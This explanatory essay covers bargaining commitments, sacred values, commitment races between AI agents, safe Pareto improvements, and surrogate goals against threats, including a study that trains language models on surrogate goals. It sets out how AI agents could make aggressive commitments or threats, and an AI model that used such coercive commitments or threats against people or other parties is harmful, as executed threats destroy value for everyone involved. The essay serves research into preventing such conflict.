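Schelling's standard example, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), is a buyer who would like to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, so the buyer gains nothing by claiming that $16,000 is his limit. Schelling advises him to "make it true" by signing an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 or else forfeit $5,000. At any higher price, the buyer would now pay more than $21,000 in total, including the forfeit, so the seller can only take $16,000 or lose the sale.

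The seller can undo the bet by offering the third party a small sum to release the buyer. The third party should accept, because otherwise the house sells for $16,000 and the third party gets nothing from the bet. The buyer therefore does better with a third party who is hard to reach, or with many bets.

Reputation can often bind a negotiator as a contract would. Union officials may persuade their members that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for less than $2, and then truthfully tell management that they can't accept $1.60. Governments stir up public opinion before talks so that any concession will look like appeasement. Schelling's negotiators trap themselves on purpose, unlike Goddard's leaders, whose own arguments trap them unintentionally. Schelling concedes that an observer can seldom tell whether the trap was deliberate.

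### When both sides bind themselves

Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 100, and each demands either 60 or 40. If both demand 60, they get nothing. If both demand 40, they share the remaining 20. A's payoff comes first:

| | B demands 60 | B demands 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 60 | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| A demands 40 | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

If neither side can commit to a demand in advance, each has to guess what the other will do. In the symmetric equilibrium, each demands 60 a fifth of the time and gets 48 on average. If A can visibly commit to demanding 60 before B acts, B has to choose between 40 and nothing, so A gets 60. B has the same incentive, so each side wants to commit first.

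Schelling imagines two bargainers who commit to their demands by letter. Signing a demand binds the sender immediately, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. Suppose A expects B to sign at the first opportunity. If A waits, it gets 40. If it signs now, it gets 60, unless B has already signed, in which case both get nothing. A does better by signing if it thinks the chance that B has already signed is below one third. If both sides put that chance at a quarter, both sign and get nothing.

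Most people can break a commitment if they are willing to accept the resulting loss. In a 1982 model, the economist Vincent Crawford assumed that neither bargainer knows how much the other would lose by backing down. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) reports that talks can fail in this model, and that when large losses are unlikely, every equilibrium includes some risk of failure.

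A simplified version shows why people who can probably back down may still fail to agree. Suppose that after both sides demand 60, each has a 10% chance of discovering that it can't retreat. Otherwise it can retreat at a loss of 5. If only one side is stuck, the other retreats and gets 35, and if neither is stuck, a coin toss decides who retreats. Against an opponent who demands 60, demanding 60 is then worth about 47, while a modest demand gets 40. Against a modest opponent, demanding 60 gets 60 instead of 50. So both sides always demand 60, and 1% of negotiations collapse because both are stuck. A modest demand becomes the better reply to a demand of 60 only when the chance of being stuck reaches about 40%.

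### Telling a sacred value from a tactic

Someone who refuses every offer for a shrine might be doing so for any of these reasons:

- Sincere: she holds the shrine sacred and has never thought about what refusing might gain her.
- Feigned: she would sell at the right price but pretends otherwise.
- Adopted: she really does hold it sacred, but she or her community came to do so because it gets them better terms.
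- Installed: she is an envoy whose government gave her no authority to sell, or she is an AI system whose developer built it to refuse.

A large private offer should tempt someone who only pretends to hold a value sacred, because she has no audience to impress. So when some people refuse to deny God for money, even on a piece of paper they can burn, their refusal suggests that they are sincere. But a patient pretender may also turn down several private offers to see how high they go, or because she suspects the bidder will publish her answer.

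An adopted value would pass this test, because its holder now sincerely holds it. The rabbis who urged Jews to visit the Temple Mount so that negotiators would treat it as non-negotiable had a tactical reason, but a child who grows up making those visits may not. An opponent might find evidence of the tactical origin in the history, for instance if devotion to a place grew whenever talks were approaching. That evidence wouldn't make the present believers any more willing to give the place up in a trade, but it might be a reason not to reward them, since other communities would notice that devotion wins concessions.

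An installed rule may be the easiest to recognise. An envoy without authority to make a deal can discuss a price calmly and still say no, but the bidder can then take the offer to whoever wrote her instructions. Schelling's ideal envoy works for a board of directors that can't meet again for months, so the bidder can't quickly get her instructions changed.

In *Passions within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions can bind people too. Smith would like to steal a $200 briefcase from Jones, who would lose $300 in earnings by going to court over it. If Jones acts only on his material interests, Smith can steal it safely. But if Jones would go to court out of anger, Smith leaves the briefcase alone, and Jones never loses the $300. This works only if Smith can tell what Jones is like. Frank thought people often can, because we don't fully control our faces and voices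 and because our habits become known over the years.

On Frank's account, Jones's anger is sincere even though people may have such tempers because they benefit from them, so sincere and adopted refusals aren't sharply distinct. Similarly, Schelling notes that a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. Questionnaires don't capture such physical signs, though, and a leader can point to an angry crowd without being angry himself.

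Advanced AI systems might be able to edit their own goals, and others might be able to inspect their code and predict what they will do. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that this transparency would make aggressive commitments more credible, and so more attractive, but would also let agents verify each other's cooperative commitments.

### Commitment races

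Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who choose purely by expected consequences, and don't care how the available options came about, could end up in the position of Schelling's letter writers. Kokotajlo calls these agents bullies and cowards because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to any credible threat unless they expect that to invite more threats. Whoever commits first can therefore push the others around.

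Whether an agent commits "first" depends on what it has learned about the others when it commits, not on clock time. An agent that studies its rival carefully before choosing may discover that the rival has already committed, and then it has to adapt. So each agent has a reason to commit while it still knows very little.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each decide to punish bullies severely, but they define bullying differently. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution allows as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. They meet years later and are locked into war. This can happen even if the two standards are close. Nash's solution gave the linear party about 67% in its bargain with the square-root party, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give it 62% and the other party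 38%. If each party insists on the standard that favours it, their demands add up to 105%.

Kokotajlo argues that even agents clever enough to rewrite themselves may not see this coming, because they are under pressure to commit before thinking it through. To the objection that people rarely make ruinous threats, Kokotajlo replies that people, unlike these agents, can't bind themselves for life by editing a line of code. One of Kokotajlo's friends, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until she got candy, and luckily she couldn't commit to it. Even so, Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

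One reply is to ignore commitments that the other side made only because it expected them to work. If A and B are dividing 100, and A knows before binding itself that B will never accept less than 50, A gains nothing by demanding 60. But B's policy is itself a commitment, and A may have bound itself while expecting B to behave differently. A softer policy does less damage in that case. If B accepts a demand for 60 with 80% probability, A would get 48 on average by making it, less than the 50 it could get by asking for half. If A makes the demand anyway, they still reach a deal 80% of the time.

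*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, argued that an agent could resist this kind of pressure by committing itself before simulating its rival. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw, but still thinks the proposal might keep a small overlap between two commitments, such as the 5% above, from escalating into disaster.

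### A safe improvement, step by step

Agents that can read each other's instructions can also make their commitments conditional on those instructions. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A player can submit a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and if both submit it, both cooperate. Bargaining is harder because the players also have to agree on which deal to make.

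In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes that don't require such an agreement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds no matter how the parties would otherwise have played.

Their example is two countries that want the same oil-rich desert. Each parliament leaves the decision to an expert representative, who can demand the desert or let the other side have it. A country without an army would be invaded, so both representatives raise one, and the payoffs are:

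| | B demands | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| A demands | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| A refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither country had an army, the payoffs would be the same except that two rival demands would lead to no war, and each country would get 1. The parliaments can use this as follows:

1. Each parliament forbids its representative to raise an army, provided the other parliament does the same.
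2. Each tells its representative to treat a clash of unarmed demands as being worth −3, as bad as a war, though it is really worth 1 to the country. It could pay the representative accordingly.
3. The representatives now face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands as before.
4. Whenever they would have started a war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. Nothing else changes.

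The parliaments don't need to know how likely war was. If each representative would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, as in the symmetric equilibrium, war would have occurred one time in 16, and each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. If war had been certain, each country's payoff rises by 4.

This assumes that the representatives never choose an option when another would be better for them whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. It also assumes that each can see the other's instructions and is bound by its own. Step 2 is probably the hardest for them to follow, because a representative who privately knows that a clash is harmless has a strong incentive to demand more.

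In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study promises that others can check afterwards by watching what the players do, such as a promise not to use certain options. Such promises would suit states, which can't read each other's code but can check physical facts such as how many tanks the other has.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) also allows payments. In one example, a game of chicken, two daring players get −9 each, a daring player gets 5 while a swerving one gets 1, and two swerving players get 3 each. With payments and an extra option that neither would normally use, the players can change these payoffs to −2 each, 5 and 3, and 4 each. Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so the strategic situation is unchanged and nobody is worse off. In randomly generated games, payments made such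 improvements much more common and larger. If the players can also sell outsiders a contract that pays according to the result, improvements exist in nearly every game except those in which the payoffs always add up to the same total.

Two faiths could try this with a shrine. Each could keep claiming the whole site, whereas a lottery would require each to grant that its rival might rightfully own it. They would still have to agree on what happens when both insist. They might keep the shrine locked until one side relents, and tell their envoys to negotiate as if a locked shrine were as bad as a war. But believers gain nothing from this if they already think a locked shrine is that bad.

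### Would each side agree to it?

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, ask whether each party would choose such an arrangement independently. They imagine two AI assistants scheduling a meeting for their principals. One principal values the first slot at 3 and the second at 1, and the other reverses these values. Both value a third slot at 1 and no meeting at 0. Each principal expects the other's program to yield to one that always insists on its principal's preferred slot, so both submit programs that always insist, and they never meet.

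DiGiovanni and colleagues would add a renegotiation step. The programs first work out what they would do by default. If the defaults clash and both programs propose the same improvement, such as the third slot, they take it. Otherwise they follow their defaults. Under certain assumptions, each party expects to do at least as well if it is willing to renegotiate up to the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. That payoff is 1 in the scheduling game. In the game with the prize of 100, it is 40 if only the listed divisions are possible, so a clash would waste 20 instead of the whole prize.

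The theory assumes that the programs can read each other perfectly and that nobody expects punishment for being willing to renegotiate. It also guarantees an improvement only over the demands the parties would otherwise have made, and knowing that each side will get at least 40 might change those demands. If a clash between two demands for 60 still leaves each side with 40, asking for 60 can't do worse than asking for 40 and may do better. Both may then always ask for 60 and get 40 each, less than the 48 they averaged in the original game. The parliaments' second instruction guards against this because their representatives still fear a clash as much as before.

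People could also rule out these improvements by accident. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) outlines plans to test whether AI models endorse commitments or reasoning that would rule out such improvements.

### Threats and surrogate goals

A bargainer who refuses to concede leaves the other side with whatever it would have had without a deal. Someone making a threat says she will leave the other side worse off than that, usually by doing something she has no other reason to do. The shrine owner who won't sell is only refusing, but she would be making a threat if she said she would burn down her neighbour's temple unless he paid her.

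Suppose Alice threatens to do something that harms Bob by 50 and herself by 1, unless he gives her 10. The threat is worth making if there is more than a one in eleven chance that he gives in. If Bob is sure to refuse, and Alice knows it, she won't threaten him. But if she misjudges him, she may carry out the threat, and Bob loses 50.

Surrogate goals are meant to remove that last loss. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term the following year. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggests that an agent start to care intensely about something meaningless, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If Bob adopts this goal, Alice can threaten to make the sphere. He gives in as often as before,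 but if he refuses and she carries out the threat, she makes a sphere instead of harming something he originally cared about.

Baumann tentatively compares this to the way people react when somebody burns a flag or a holy book. If an enemy can enrage a nation by burning its flag, they have less need to burn one of its towns. Presumably nobody planned this reaction, but it suggests that a sacred symbol could protect what it stands for, if enemies attacked the symbol instead.

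Surrogate goals are hard to implement. Alice has to believe that Bob really cares about the sphere, but once he does care, he has a reason to hide it. She may punish him for the change if threats against the sphere are less attractive to her than the old ones. If they are more attractive, he will face more of them. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually won't know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is. Bob may also be tempted to adopt a second surrogate goal to draw threats away from the sphere. Baumann thinks Bob could avoid this by also caring about keeping his new values.

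In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn cash. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the other version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead. A model passes if it gives in to both threats equally often.

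Simply explaining the idea in the prompt worked badly. A three-step procedure did much better: one prompt detects a threat to burn money, another rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and a third answers the rewritten version without mentioning surrogate goals. Training a model on examples worked about as well but had more side effects. When the models could stop money from burning and nobody was making a threat, training changed their choices by about 9%, compared with 1–5% for the three-step procedure.

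The study used old models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In early trials they often gave in to pointless threats too, so the researchers had to instruct them not to. The study also tested only the target of the threats, not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to burning money.

### What executed threats could destroy

Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay on compromise for Forethought treats threats as one of the main reasons to doubt that bargaining would lead to a very good future. Suppose Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed.

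Even a few executed threats could matter enormously. If a view counts suffering 100 times as heavily as an equal amount of happiness, and threateners use 1% of all resources to cause suffering, the suffering outweighs the happiness from the other 99%. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider several kinds of moral view, assuming that executed threats use a small but meaningful share of resources. They expect a mostly great future only on views that put an upper limit on value, add good and bad together before applying the limit, and don't weigh bad much more heavily than good. On the other views, they think such a future is uncertain or unlikely.

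Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people who are willing. A party that wants no torture anywhere in the universe is especially vulnerable, because anyone who controls a spare galaxy can threaten to allow torture there. A firm policy of never giving in would help if every potential threatener knew about it and believed it, but the party would still suffer whenever one of them wrongly expected it to give in.

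Moorhouse and MacAskill haven't studied threats in depth, and they say little public work on them exists, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. They think society should try hard to prevent the most destructive threats, even if this requires large sacrifices. They are less sure that every party would accept a legal system capable of preventing them, or that such a system would last.
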